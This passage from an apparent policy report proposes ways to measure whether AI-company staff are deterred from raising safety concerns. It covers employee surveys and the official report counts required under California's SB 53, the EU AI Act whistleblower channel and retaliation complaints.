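The reporting rate can change even if nobody's willingness to speak does. Suppose 60 percent of experienced staff with a concern raise it, and 40 percent of new staff do. If new staff grow from 10 to 30 percent of those with a concern, the overall rate drops from 58 to 54 percent. Such a shift could plausibly happen, since the number of technical safety staff has been growing by about 21 percent a year, according to the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The host should publish a second rate that uses the first year's mix of experience, employer and job.

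If journalists or regulators watch the rate, companies will have an incentive to raise it. Suppose 100 employees have a serious concern and 50 of them raise it. Managers then encourage staff to log every minor worry, and 50 other people do. The rate rises from 50 to 67 percent, although 50 serious concerns are still not being raised. Counting only concerns that respondents rate 4 or 5 would remove most of this effect. Managers can also press staff to answer favourably, which is a good reason for outsiders to choose the sample and for the host not to rank companies.

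The host should use the same wording every year to avoid the doubt that the Merit Systems Protection Board created when it changed its questions in 1983. If a question has to change, half the sample should get the old version for one year.

Before the first wave, the host should publish the size of change that would count as a warning. A survey that uses the usual 5 percent threshold has about a 2.5 percent chance each year of showing a significant fall when nothing has changed. Over ten yearly comparisons, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 22 percent. The host could require two signs together before counting a change as a warning, for example a 10-point fall in the reporting rate for serious concerns and a similar fall in the fictional case that leaves out the colleague's fate. It should also commit to publishing the response rate, because a sharp drop could be a sign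 of fear.

A survey that starts in 2027 can't show how people felt before OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in October 2026. Respondents could try to recall how they felt, but later events could affect their answers. The first wave would be a baseline for measuring the effect of the next event.

### Official counts

The most promising official source is a forthcoming annual summary of reports from covered employees, the staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the Attorney General to produce it for the governor and the legislature. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of required reports, lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027.

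The law requires only "anonymized and aggregated information", so the summary could be a single total. The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or an employee's confidentiality. Researchers can't check the summary against the original reports, because the law exempts those from public records requests.

The published total will cover reports that the Attorney General has *reviewed* since the previous summary. If employees send 12 reports every year, but the office reviews six in the first year and 18 in the second, the published total will triple even though employees are reporting at the same rate.

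The summary also won't show how many people could have reported. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, "covered employee" could mean a few members of a safety team or anyone with some responsibility for information security. Contractors appear to fall outside it. The institute also notes that the law does not require the state to keep a report confidential, which may deter people from the start. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier developer, the kind of company the law covers. If legislators widen it, the number of reports may jump.

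The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a similar annual summary of critical safety incidents, also from January 2027. Comparing the two summaries would give a rough idea of whether employees report more when more goes wrong. But employees are also protected when they report that a company has hidden an incident, and they have less to report when companies disclose incidents promptly. Few employee reports alongside many disclosed incidents could therefore reflect prompt disclosure rather than chilling.

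Other states may add to the data. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Researchers could combine figures from different states only if those states define "employee" and "report" the same way.

The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for reports about the AI Act at the end of November 2025. It accepts reports from employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A count of these reports would be useful, but figures from before and after 2 August 2026 would not be directly comparable, because EU protection against retaliation has covered the reports only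 since that date. A later rise could mean that staff felt safer, or that more of them had heard of the channel. The Commission takes other complaints through a form that requires a name and contact details (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*), and these should be counted separately.

Researchers could count the retaliation complaints that labour agencies, such as California's Labor Commissioner, receive each year. Agency totals cover every industry, so researchers would have to request the complaints against named AI developers and read each one to see whether it concerned safety. The counts would be small and arrive late, and they may leave out people who sue or settle privately.

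Companies have the earliest counts of reported concerns. AIWI found that in all six of its AI cases involving publicly named people, the person tried internal channels before going outside. SB 53 already requires large developers to share reports from their anonymous channel, and their responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter, so publishing the number of reports each year would take them little extra work. Outsiders could not verify the figures, but they could compare them with what employees told the survey.

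| Concerns in the survey | Reports inside companies | Reports to authorities | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Down | Up | Staff have lost faith in internal channels |
| Steady | Down | Down | More staff are keeping quiet |
| Steady | Up | Down | Staff trust internal channels more, or managers steer them there |
| Down | Down | Down | Staff see fewer problems |

When reports fall everywhere but concerns hold steady, the reasons people give for staying silent, along with the fictional cases, can help show whether people are afraid to report or think reporting would change nothing.

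California judges may also want this evidence. When an employee sues for retaliation under SB 53 and asks for a temporary order, such as reinstatement while the case continues, the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. Judges have usually had to estimate such effects from common sense. If an earlier wave of the fictional cases had set a baseline, a short extra wave sent to the employee's colleagues soon after a dismissal could give judges better evidence. At a single company, it would probably detect only a very large change.
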